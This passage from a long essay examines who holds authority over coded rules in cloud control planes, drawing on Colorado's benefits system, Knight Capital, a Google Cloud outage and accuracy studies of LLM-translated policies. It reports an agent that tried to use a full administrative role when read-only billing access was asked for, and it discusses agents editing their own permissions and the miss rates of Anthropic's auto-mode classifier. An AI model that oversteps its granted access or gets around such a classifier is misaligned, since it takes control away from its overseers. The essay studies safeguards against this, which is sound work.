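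The last case divides people who care most about results from those who care most about understanding. Suppose the owner of a rule can't read the language it is written in, but has tested it on 10,000 realistic past requests without an error. She can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar requests is below 0.03%, or about 220 errors in a year of 730,000 requests. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the same two conditions to scientists who use machine learning, holds that tracing fails if nobody can understand how a system's behavior unfolds, although it treats control as a matter of degree. Tests can also miss important cases. Without a husky in snow, they would never have exposed the wolf classifier's flaw, and tests on last year's requests don't cover this year's new machines. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven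 require an understanding of what a system can do and what effects it may have, which isn't the same as being able to read it. Pilots rely on engineers for much of what they know about their aircraft. An owner who can describe which requests the rule will refuse, and knows what kinds of request she hasn't tested, may foresee its effects better than a colleague who has read the whole rule but never tested it.

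## Whether written rules hand authority to those who write them

An owner who can't read her own rule depends on someone else to have turned her aim into the right conditions. Even an owner who can read it has usually left the details to an engineer. One argument holds that this dependence takes authority away from the people formally in charge:

1. A general aim, such as avoiding waste, does not settle how to treat every request.
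2. Whoever turns the aim into code therefore has to make choices that the aim left open.
3. Those choices bind every later request that the rule covers.
4. The people formally in charge often do not see or understand the choices.
5. So authority over the requests moves to the people who write the rules.

A policy's aims clearly leave choices open, and the choices written into code bind later requests. How well the people in charge understand those choices varies between organizations. Even where they understand very little, the rule writers have not necessarily gained the authority their superiors lost.

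### What an aim leaves open

Writing rules for a simple aim can require many choices, as a test environment run by the UK government shows. According to NDX's *Empty AWS Sandbox*, the National Digital Exchange (NDX) gives a public body an AWS account for 24 hours, pays up to $50 of the bill and then deletes everything. Its spending rules are mainly meant to keep these trials cheap. *Service Control Policies* (2026), an inventory from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), lists the limits. Users can launch only a few types of small machine. Storage volumes can't exceed 500 GB, and an automatically scaled group can't exceed ten machines. The rules block two of Anthropic's more expensive model families, Opus and Sonnet, but allow the cheaper Haiku. Someone else with the same aim could have allowed Sonnet but fewer machines.

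Even a precise aim can leave decisions to the person who writes the rule. If an organization's board resolves that agents may reserve at most 16 machines, its engineer still has to choose whether the limit applies to each request, each agent or the whole organization. The board may never have thought about this.

Other choices come from the limits of the tools rather than the aim. The UK accounts allow only about 140 services because those are the ones the clean-up program can delete afterwards. A local council that wants to test a different service can't, even if it would cost almost nothing. Citron's 2008 article on automated government decisions, *Technological Due Process*, describes a similar case in which technical staff influenced the aim itself as well as its translation into code. A legal-services employee in Massachusetts told Citron that technology specialists had talked officials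 out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

The choices also restrict later requests slightly less than the argument assumes. The UK policies exempt certain administrative roles, so anyone who can use one of those roles can do things other users can't. Whoever decides who gets these roles therefore has part of the authority over the accounts.

### From case officers to system designers

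Scholars of public administration noticed this shift long before anyone applied the idea to cloud computing. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that front-line officials, whom he called *street-level bureaucrats*, in effect make policy by deciding individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how computers changed these officials' discretion in two Dutch systems.

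In the older of the two, officials had a great deal of freedom to decide which students were gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much each should get. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might decide that the student could pay for his own education. The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored information and printed decisions. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person considered the case only if the student filed an objection.

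Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later take the circumstances into account. For example, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign was missing. Then cameras began to record license plates, and a central agency's computers sent out fixed fines. Neither the law nor the agency's procedures allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

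Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means and which databases to connect. In the student grant system, for example, an administrative court rejected the way they had turned the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm.

In the two cases, choices moved away from front-line officials, but not all of them went to programmers. The 1986 law set out the assessment process in detail, and a change in the law, along with new software, ended the individual assessment of speeding cases. Some of the old discretion therefore went to the legislature, which had a better claim to it than a front-line official. Bovens and Zouridis accept that politicians approved the new laws and the spending on computers, but add that nobody explicitly debated whether the transformation was desirable. This supports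 the claim that those in charge didn't see what they were choosing.

They limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases under a legal framework. They expect the change to come most easily where the law has an if-then form, and leave open whether it would reach teaching, nursing or policing. Their description closely fits a control plane that handles 2,000 requests a day under if-then rules, but not a committee that decides which research to fund.

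### Colorado's 900 incorrect rules

Colorado provides the best-documented case of officials losing track of their own rules. In September 2004 the state launched a computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes) and other benefits. According to Citron, code writers embedded more than 900 incorrect rules in it between then and April 2007. She cites the system's release notes, which recorded corrections to its rules, so the number probably leaves out mistakes that nobody had found.

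One of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Other mistakes gave people benefits they did not qualify for, such as food stamps for college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

State programmers had entered the policies into the system's *decision tables*, which stored its rules, while a private company, EDS, built the engine that applied them. The mistaken rules therefore came mainly from the state's own employees. A review by the consultancy Deloitte attributed some of them to programmers who had misinterpreted the policy.

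The Denver Post reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, but the correction appears in release notes from March 2007, 22 months later. Front-line workers meanwhile regained some discretion, but only by entering fictitious data into the state's records to get around the system's errors.

The share of food stamp decisions with errors rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. Incorrect rules were probably not the only cause. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) says workers had to go through as many as 80 screens for a moderately complex application and copy data by hand between interfaces. It adds that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 because of food stamp processing errors.

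The Colorado case supports the premise that people in charge may not understand the rules, but it is much weaker support for the conclusion that authority passes to those who write them. As *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) observes of benefits systems from this period, programmers embedded wrong rules more often by mistake or inattention. A programmer who accidentally cuts off cancer patients has affected them without deciding to. She didn't foresee the effect, and the patients had no practical way to hold her to account, so she would fail the five-part test for meaningful authority, as her superiors would. The officials had lost control of the decision, but nobody else had gained it.

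This may be worse than a transfer of authority, because nobody can defend or reconsider the decision. The problem could also grow. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, there may be no programmer to ask.

### Policies that Amazon writes for its customers

In cloud computing, the writer of a rule may not work for the organization it governs. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new type of account, available so far to a limited number of customers, in which AWS manages the organization's policies. A service control policy that "cannot be changed" prevents every user in a project from closing the account, leaving the organization or altering certain roles that AWS manages. Other policies restrict changes to billing and contact settings, and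 AWS removes those if the customer turns on what it calls advanced features.

AWS says these controls protect the defaults it set up to help customers build quickly. A small company with no cloud specialist may benefit from giving up a power it didn't know how to use in exchange for rules that experts wrote. AWS also publishes the full text of the policies, so customers and outsiders can check what they block.

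A customer who sets a spend limit chooses the amount, but may not notice that AWS chooses which actions to block as a project nears it. The AWS policies deny a long list of actions, including launching machines and starting training jobs in SageMaker, but not buying the kind of reservation in the running example. These policies would therefore not stop the agent from spending $191,000 on 64 machines, though another control might.

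### Who wrote the UK's 19 policies

The UK test environment has a more complicated division of labor. CDDO lists 19 service control policies, of which one is AWS's default and the other 18 come from four management sources, meaning the tools that install them. The inventory doesn't show who wrote the policies, but this can partly be worked out from the team's other documents.

Four policies come from Control Tower, an AWS service for setting up and governing groups of accounts. Eight come from the Landing Zone Accelerator, an AWS tool that builds such a setup from configuration files. CDDO's *LZA Configuration* (2026) shows that these eight are files in the team's own repository, based on a ready-made configuration. The team manages four more with Terraform. According to CDDO's *Terraform SCP Management* (2026), it set up that system to override and extend the default policies of Innovation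 Sandbox, AWS's product for handing out temporary accounts. The last two come from Innovation Sandbox, whose source code AWS publishes. CDDO's *Repository Inventory* (2026) describes the UK version as a *fork*, a separate copy that the team can edit.

| Group | Number | Who wrote the text | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS default | 1 | AWS | AWS, though the team can replace the policy |
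| Control Tower | 4 | Probably AWS | Probably AWS |
| Landing Zone Accelerator | 8 | Unclear: a ready-made configuration, perhaps with the team's edits | The team |
| Terraform | 4 | The team, building on the sandbox product's defaults | The team |
| Innovation Sandbox core | 2 | Probably AWS at first, perhaps with the team's edits | The team, in its own copy |

On this reading, the team can rewrite 14 of the 19 policies, although it may have drafted only four of them. For those 14, the power to change the text matters more than who wrote it. Amazon could hold most of the authority over these accounts if authority depended on authorship, but the team has already overridden Amazon's defaults when they interfered with trials it wanted to support, such as some uses of AWS's document-reading service.

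That power is less useful if the team doesn't know which policies are in force. The inventory describes each of the Control Tower policies only as a "Managed guardrail", without saying what it does, although the team may know more than it wrote down. It also warns that two tools may both be limiting which regions people can use, and recommends documenting which team owns which policies. Yet CDDO's *Terraform Resources (Organization Management)* states that the repositories do not overlap. If the same limit does exist in two places, AWS will still refuse the request after an administrator removes one copy, because a single denial is enough to block it.

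### Whether approvals would keep authority in place

Defenders of coded rules can point out that people can read, test and contest them. Citron could describe Colorado's mistakes one by one because the state had recorded its corrections. Nobody could have listed the Dutch grant officers' mistakes in the same way, because their reasons differed from case to case and may never have been written down. When the administrative court rejected the treatment of travel expenses, it was ruling on a choice that affected every student the algorithm covered. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in comparable agencies which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them.

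These advantages depend on the rules being available. Citron writes that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. A family that lost its food stamps therefore couldn't readily tell whether the rule was wrong or the information about the family was. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that parliament review how software translates the law, that agencies put their decision trees online, and that *hardship clauses* let people draw attention to circumstances the algorithm ignores. An organization could do much the same for computing by showing every engineer its limits and letting any of them ask a person for an exception.

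Case-by-case approval also shifts authority, to whoever frames the request. The Dutch officers of the early 1980s were formally responsible for each grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. The research that Bovens and Zouridis cite found the most errors where a system supported only part of the decision, because officials then relied on it too heavily. Similarly, an agent that asks for 64 machines has already chosen the number, described the experiment and perhaps left out the option of using eight. The approver can ask about alternatives only if she thinks of them.

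An organization can't avoid the problem by replacing its rules with case-by-case approval. Doing so shifts influence from the engineer who wrote a limit to the agent that words the request, and the agent's influence is harder to see. The engineer is probably a colleague whom others can question, and her text stays the same between requests. The agent can frame each request differently, and an approver who sees only one request has nothing to compare it with.

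A more fundamental reply is that people can delegate authority without losing it. A manager who lets an engineer set limits, and can change them whenever she likes, keeps her authority, as an employer does over a trusted employee. The UK team, for example, took choices back from its supplier when it needed to. Colorado is a harder case. The state had undisputed legal power over the cancer rule, employed the programmers who maintained the tables, and could have ordered a correction at any time. That power did little for the patients, because the rule remained for almost two years even though newspapers had reported the problem and lawyers had sued.

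The reply therefore works only if someone in charge would notice a bad choice and could reverse it before it did serious harm. If the organization can't cancel a reservation, that person would have to notice the problem before the agent made the purchase. If they can't notice in time, authority has moved to the rule's writer if the writer knows what the rule will do, and otherwise nobody has it.

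### A legal duty to control the limits

US stock market regulators have tried to prevent this by law. Brokers give computers direct access to exchanges, and a faulty program can place a huge number of orders before anyone reacts. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore adopted the Market Access Rule, which it explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

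*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", but the broker may, by written contract, give control over specific regulatory compliance checks to another registered broker that is a customer and is better placed to carry them out. It may not hand over control of the financial limits this way, and it remains responsible in any case. At least once a year, the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

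Brokers can meet this duty without writing their own software. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports that SEC staff allow tools from independent suppliers if the broker keeps exclusive control over them and investigates them itself. A supplier can therefore write a control without having authority over it, much as with the UK team's copy of Innovation Sandbox. A similar duty for cloud customers might prevent them from relying on AWS's spend-limit policies alone, since AWS decides which actions those policies block.

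Some brokers have given up control of their limits despite a legal duty to keep it. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that used suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their financial thresholds. FINRA's *Market Access* adds that some firms were not sure what their thresholds were.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

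On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after the program that sent its orders to exchanges malfunctioned for about 45 minutes. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Years earlier, Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened, customers' orders on that server activated the old function, which kept buying and selling regardless of how much it had already traded.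 It produced about four million trades from 212 small orders.

The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold. They began to build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so it had no effect on the router.

Knight relied on its staff to notice problems instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

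The SEC found that Knight had violated the parts of the rule on adequate controls, written descriptions, regular reviews and certification. It did not find that Knight had let anyone else control its limits. As far as the order shows, Knight met the duty of exclusive control, but this did nothing to prevent the loss. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute, and complying with the separate duty to block orders above a capital threshold would probably have stopped the trading much earlier.

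The chief executive's certification did not help either. In March 2012 he should have certified that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply and did not notice the drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed a report with a similar error, and all of them believed that Knight was in compliance. Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive was accountable for the controls and had the power to change them, but he didn't understand what they left out.

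The rule was more useful after the loss, when it gave the SEC grounds to act against Knight for lacking proper controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, in what the SEC (2013) called the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of Knight's loss, so fear of a similar loss probably gave other brokers a stronger reason to check their systems. One failure can't show how many accidents the rule has prevented, because when a limit works, it stops the orders and the SEC has nothing to investigate.

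According to the SEC, a simple second check of the July installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Knight had no written procedure requiring this check, so a single technician could change the software that placed its trades without anyone reviewing the result.

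## Who may change the rules, and what happens when software does

Many organizations require a second person to check changes to the rules in their control plane. The *amendment path* is the steps by which someone proposes a rule, others review and adopt it, and software puts it into effect.

### From an edit to a rule in force

Suppose an engineer wants to raise the limit on agents' reservations from 16 machines to 100. The rule is stored in a *repository*, which keeps every earlier version of its files and records who changed what. She edits a copy of the rule and submits the change with a short explanation.

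Software then runs the rule's tests. One of them probably checks that a request for 17 machines is refused. That test now fails, so the engineer has to change it too, which makes the edit harder to miss. The tests can't show whether 100 is a sensible number, because she decides which results pass.

The rule's owners review the change next. Code-hosting services such as GitHub let an organization name the people responsible for particular files and block any change to those files until one of those people approves it. After approval, someone *merges* the change, which makes it part of the official version. A program then compares the official version with the live system and corrects any differences. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that manages its whole configuration this way, so that people can review each change and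 see the earlier versions.

A careful team releases a new rule in stages. It may first log the rule's decisions without enforcing them, as AWS allows for its agent policies, and then enforce the rule in one account before the others. If something goes wrong, the team can restore the old version within minutes.

Restoring the old version does not recover money that agents have already spent. Under the limit of 16 machines, a 72-hour reservation costs at most about $48,000. Under the limit of 100, an agent can buy 64 machines for $191,000, and several agents together could reach AWS's cap of 256 machines on one date, for about $765,000. The reviewer would have seen two changed numbers, one in the rule and one in its test.

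### Hart's two kinds of rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished *primary rules*, which govern what people do, from *secondary rules*, which govern the primary rules. The limit of 16 machines is a primary rule. Hart described three kinds of secondary rule, and a control plane has a counterpart to each. A *rule of recognition* determines which rules are valid, for example by counting only the official version in the repository. *Rules of change* determine who may make or repeal rules, for example by requiring an owner's approval. *Rules of adjudication* determine who decides whether an action breaks a rule.

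The secondary rules largely determine who is in charge. An agent that may reserve only 16 machines but can edit the file containing the limit is under weaker control than one that may reserve 100 and can't edit anything. Similarly, whoever can change an ask rule has more authority than the approver who answers its prompts.

The secondary rules can themselves be changed. The repository's administrators can usually remove the requirement for an owner's approval, and whoever controls the organization's management account can often override the administrators. Hart thought that in law such a chain ends with a rule of recognition that no further rule makes valid. It exists because officials accept it and act on it. In computing, the chain ends with whoever holds the credentials. A written procedure may give two owners the final say, but an administrator who can edit the live policy directly also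 has the final say in practice.

A court can void a law if the legislature did not follow the proper procedure, but a control plane usually applies whatever policy it has loaded, even one that nobody intended.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

An unintended policy disrupted Google Cloud worldwide in June 2025. Ventrata, whose checkout system was affected, reprints Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

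Google uses a program called Service Control to check whether requests to its cloud services are authorized and within quota. Each region runs its own copy, which reads policies from a regional database. Google copies policy changes to every region almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide.

On May 29, Google added code to Service Control for additional quota checks. It released the code region by region, so that any fault would appear in one place first. The code could not handle missing values, but the release did not reveal this because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did. Google had not put the code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that turns on new code gradually, starting with the company's own projects. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

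At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. In each region, Service Control tried to use the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers started investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code included a "red button" that turned off the faulty check, and they had used it everywhere within 40 minutes. According to a status update preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), Google recovered by bypassing the quota check. In one large region, us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

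According to the same update, machines that customers were already renting kept running. But many requests to Google's services failed, including some that had nothing to do with quotas. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, found in its *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) that Spotify returned "unauthorized" errors throughout. The company inferred that some copies of Service Control had treated the blank fields as a refusal. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records almost three hours of disruption at the code-hosting company. The disruption affected the machines that test and release customers' software, so some customers probably couldn't change their own rules either.

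Google's report describes ordinary software that lacked error handling, so this was not an AI incident. Google called the policy change an automated quota update, but the same blank fields would have caused the same crash if a person had typed them.

The outage shows that one rule change can matter more than thousands of ordinary requests. Even if a person had perfectly reviewed every customer's request that morning, the requests would still have failed. Google released the code in stages but let the policy data, which determined what the code did, reach every region at once. An organization has the same weakness if it reviews changes to its rule files but lets anyone edit the stored number those files refer to.

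Google promised to spread policy data gradually, with time to detect problems. It also promised to make Service Control fail open.

A similar but smaller incident occurred on February 27, 2026. Google Cloud (2026) attributes 1 hour and 58 minutes of errors to a configuration change in a safety filter used by all its Gemini models, not to any decision by a model. Engineers restored the earlier configuration, and Google said it would add mandatory validation to such releases.

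### Models that draft and translate rules

AI can take four roles in making and applying rules, and people keep a different amount of authority in each. It can *draft* a rule for a person to adopt, *translate* a person's plain-language rule into code, *adopt* a change itself, or *interpret* a broad instruction case by case.

When software only drafts a rule change, a person still decides whether to adopt it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced automated help with policies that check whether an AI system's answers are correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the software identifies why a policy fails its tests and proposes a correction, and the customer approves each change before it takes effect. These policies don't control machines, but rules that do could be revised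 the same way. The customer can refuse a correction, but the software has chosen which one she considers. A correction that passes the failing test could also loosen the policy in cases no test covers.

Translation starts with a rule that a person has already chosen. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks agents' tool use against written policies. An administrator can describe a policy in English, and a language model converts it into Cedar, AWS's policy language. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks on the result. One confirms that the tools and inputs named in the policy exist. The other uses formal analysis to look for signs of error, such as a policy that allows everything or requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". The service uses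 the errors to guide corrections.

These checks catch rules that make no sense, but they do not catch a sensible rule that differs from the one the administrator wanted. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". Dogwood is a newer language whose rules can depend on an agent's earlier actions. In one example, a bank wants to block a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The bank's request does not specify whether failed transfers count, and the model wrote a rule that counts them.

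The same choice could matter for computing. Suppose an organization writes that an agent may reserve no more than 64 machines in 12 hours, and the translation counts machines in failed requests too. An agent whose request for 16 machines fails four times, perhaps because AWS has none available, will have used its whole allowance without getting a machine.

Translation can also return choices to the person in charge. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* tells users not to write that an amount must be "reasonable", because a policy needs a number. The Dogwood service sets aside instructions it can't enforce, such as a demand for sound professional judgment, and reports them. A human programmer told to keep an amount "reasonable" might have picked a number without telling anyone. But the software also resolves some ambiguities without asking, so the administrator benefits only if she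 checks them.

### How accurately models translate rules

Published accuracy figures range from about 15% to 99%, largely because researchers measure different things. In *Say What You Mean* (2025), four language models generated rules for access to connected devices and other resources from a set of 500. The best model was right 99% of the time, and a verification step corrected the remaining errors.

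*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) converted 371 of 389 plain-language policies into valid code in Rego, the rule language of Open Policy Agent. Among these, 98.9% passed tests with requests they should refuse, but only 82.2% passed tests with requests they should allow. The first figure alone doesn't show that the rules are correct, because a rule that refuses every request would pass those tests. The paper attributes the failures more to the tests than to the rules. Software generated both from the same breakdown of each policy into parts, so a misreading in the breakdown could affect both the rule and its test.

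*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of policies that ended up with correct code. A single prompt to a model produced correct code for 15.3% of 372 policies. Breaking each policy into parts and adding automatic checks raised this to 50.3%.

In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the generated rules exactly matched the reference answers for only 30–64% of sentences, but kept the original meaning for 95.7% of all 714 sentences. Several correct rules can express the same sentence, so exact matching counts some good translations as errors. About 31 sentences still got a rule that meant something else, and according to the paper, a single error can give access nobody intended.

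None of these studies tested rules for buying or running machines. They suggest that models can save an administrator a lot of work, but make enough mistakes that she still needs to read their rules before adopting them.

### Software that adopts its own changes

When an AI system adopts rule changes, rather than only drafting or translating them, the changes take effect without a person's decision. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, predicts that agents will turn broad compliance requirements into enforceable rules and deploy them. It also predicts that AI systems will impose emergency restrictions when someone discovers a new security flaw, within limits that people have approved. It adds that organizations are still exploring many of these capabilities.

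The limits on what software may change largely determine whether people stay in charge. Suppose the platform team lets software set the reservation limit anywhere between 8 and 32 machines, depending on the remaining budget. The team has accepted every result in that range and can narrow the range, so it keeps the power that Hart's rules of change describe. If the software could also change the range, the team would have given that power away, at least until someone noticed and took it back.

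Even a routine grant of access changes the rules about who may do what. Anthropic reported a case in which an agent was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier in auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt.

### A model that interprets broad instructions

Auto mode is an example of the fourth role. An organization's permission rules run first, except for the very broad allow rules, which auto mode suspends. According to Anthropic, the classifier then checks each remaining action against a list of things to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorized it. It looks at what an action would do, so an agent can't hide a dangerous command by putting it in a file and running the file. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

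The classifier is designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself, and an organization can add its own categories. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

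Anthropic's example of the deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs shows why an organization might want this kind of review. The classifier's default instructions include blocking changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent didn't create. A fixed limit of ten deletions at a time would also stop an agent from clearing away a hundred of its own finished jobs, while the classifier can consider ownership and the user's wishes. Still, the example is one success that Anthropic chose to publish, and the classifier missed about one in six overreaching actions in the company's earlier test.

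Hart argued that every general rule has clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule that bans vehicles from a park obviously covers cars, but somebody has to decide whether it covers roller skates. In auto mode, the classifier decides the doubtful cases, which gives it some influence over what the rules mean in practice. Hart also pointed out that a scorer's decision can be final without the rules of the game becoming whatever the scorer says, as long as scorers generally try to apply them. Similarly, people could keep authority over a classifier if they regularly checked some of its decisions and could overrule it. Without these checks, they wouldn't know whether the classifier was following its instructions.

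The classifier's interpretation can also change while the organization's own rules stay the same. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the change was worth making, but a customer who compared its own settings before and after would have found no difference.

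Anthropic also chooses who reviews actions by default. It made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, and administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone, so customers who know about the change can still decide who reviews actions.

### Signing off on amendments instead of requests

An organization could let rules and models handle individual requests and ask people to approve only changes to the rules. A person who approves a rule change considers thousands of future requests at once, and she can take her time. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Colleagues can also discuss the text of a rule change before it takes effect.

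This works well if amendments are rare. The table is based on three assumptions: a reviewer needs two hours to read a change closely, try some examples and question the author; a full-time reviewer can spend 30 hours a week on this; and 4.3% of machine-drafted changes misstate their purpose, as in the study of 714 sentences.

| | 5 changes a week | 500 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed to read them closely | 10 | 1,000 |
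| Full-time reviewers needed | One-third of one | 33 |
| Time for each if the team has only 10 hours | 2 hours | 72 seconds |
| Misstated changes to catch | About one every five weeks | About 21 a week |

With five rule changes a week, a careful reviewer who caught 90% of the misstated ones would let through about one a year. With 500 changes a week and only 72 seconds for each, reviewers would probably develop the same approval fatigue as people who approve individual commands. If they caught only 13.6% of the misstated changes, as testers did with planted commands, about 19 misstated rules would take effect every week, and a bad rule does more damage than a single bad command. Neither catch rate comes from a study of rule changes, and changes drafted by people would contain errors too.

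An organization could easily reach 500 rule changes a week, because models make rules quick to write. In the earlier example, a rule that took 40 hours to prepare saved work only after replacing 1,200 two-minute approvals. If a model cut the preparation to four hours, the rule would save work after replacing 120. The organization would then write rules for much rarer situations, and agents could propose an exception whenever a rule blocked them.

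A reviewer who reads changes one at a time could also approve two that are harmless separately but cause trouble together. Among 500 changes there are 124,750 possible pairs. Software can help find such interactions. When someone attaches a Cedar policy to a gateway, AWS's AgentCore analyzes the whole set of policies and can find a permission that another policy cancels out.

Human sign-off on amendments therefore keeps authority with people only if reviewers have time to understand each change and foresee its main effects. A reviewer with 72 seconds per change could refuse any change and would be accountable for all of them. But she would probably fail the first two parts of the five-part test, and the model that drafted the changes would in practice determine most of the rules' content.

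### Safeguards on amendments

The most basic safeguard is to prevent an agent from editing its own permissions. Under Anthropic's default rules, the classifier is meant to block such attempts. Because a classifier sometimes makes mistakes, it is safer to give the agent no credentials that can change the rules. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions, as Thareja and colleagues do on their platform, isn't enough because some users are administrators. An agent working for an administrator needs its own identity with fewer powers. It could still propose rule changes, but it should not be able to edit the tests or summaries that reviewers rely on.

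An organization can also require two people to approve any change that loosens a rule. Someone has to decide which changes count, and a rule's wording can mislead them. In an AWS example, a store allows bulk discounts unless an order includes limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 such items now gets the discount, even though the longer condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis tool compares the two versions and labels the new one "More permissive".

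If such a tool showed that 470 of the 500 weekly changes permitted nothing new, only 30 would need two approvals. At two hours per approval, those would take 120 hours a week, or four full-time reviewers. But InfoQ (2026) reports that the tool can't analyze Dogwood's conditions on past events. A rule that limits the total number of machines over 12 hours would close an important gap in simple limits, but it would need another kind of check. A second approval also helps less when reviewers make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses 40% of bad changes, two reviewers together miss 16% if their mistakes are unrelated and 40% if they always miss the same ones.

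Another safeguard is to let rules be tightened quickly but loosened slowly. This suits computing purchases, because a mistaken refusal usually wastes some time, whereas a mistaken permission can cost $191,000. But the Google outage shows that sudden tightening can do harm and that loosening sometimes has to be quick. Bad policy data made Google's systems reject legitimate requests, as an extremely strict rule would have, and engineers fixed the problem by turning off a check. A one-day waiting period would have greatly prolonged the outage. A quick tightening should therefore apply to one agent or account first. A few named people should also be able to bypass a failing check for a short time, with each use recorded.

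Exceptions should also expire. If the agent needs 64 machines for one experiment, the organization can raise its limit for a day instead of permanently. An organization that grants ten permanent exceptions a week will have 520 after a year, and probably nobody will remember why most of them exist. If each lasts two weeks, about 20 will be in force at any time. Expiry dates help little if software renews exceptions automatically or a person renews them without thinking. An agent can also buy a reservation just before its exception expires and keep the machines afterwards.

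A summary of the past requests that a rule change would have decided differently may help reviewers more than any other safeguard. Before someone raises the limit from 16 to 100 machines, software could run the old and new rules on the last 60,000 requests, about a month's worth. It might find nine reservations that only the new limit would have allowed, including seven for 64 machines each that one agent requested in a single night. The reviewer could then ask whether the organization should have spent about $1.3 million on those seven. That question is easier to answer than whether to raise a limit from 16 to 100, and the review could take minutes.

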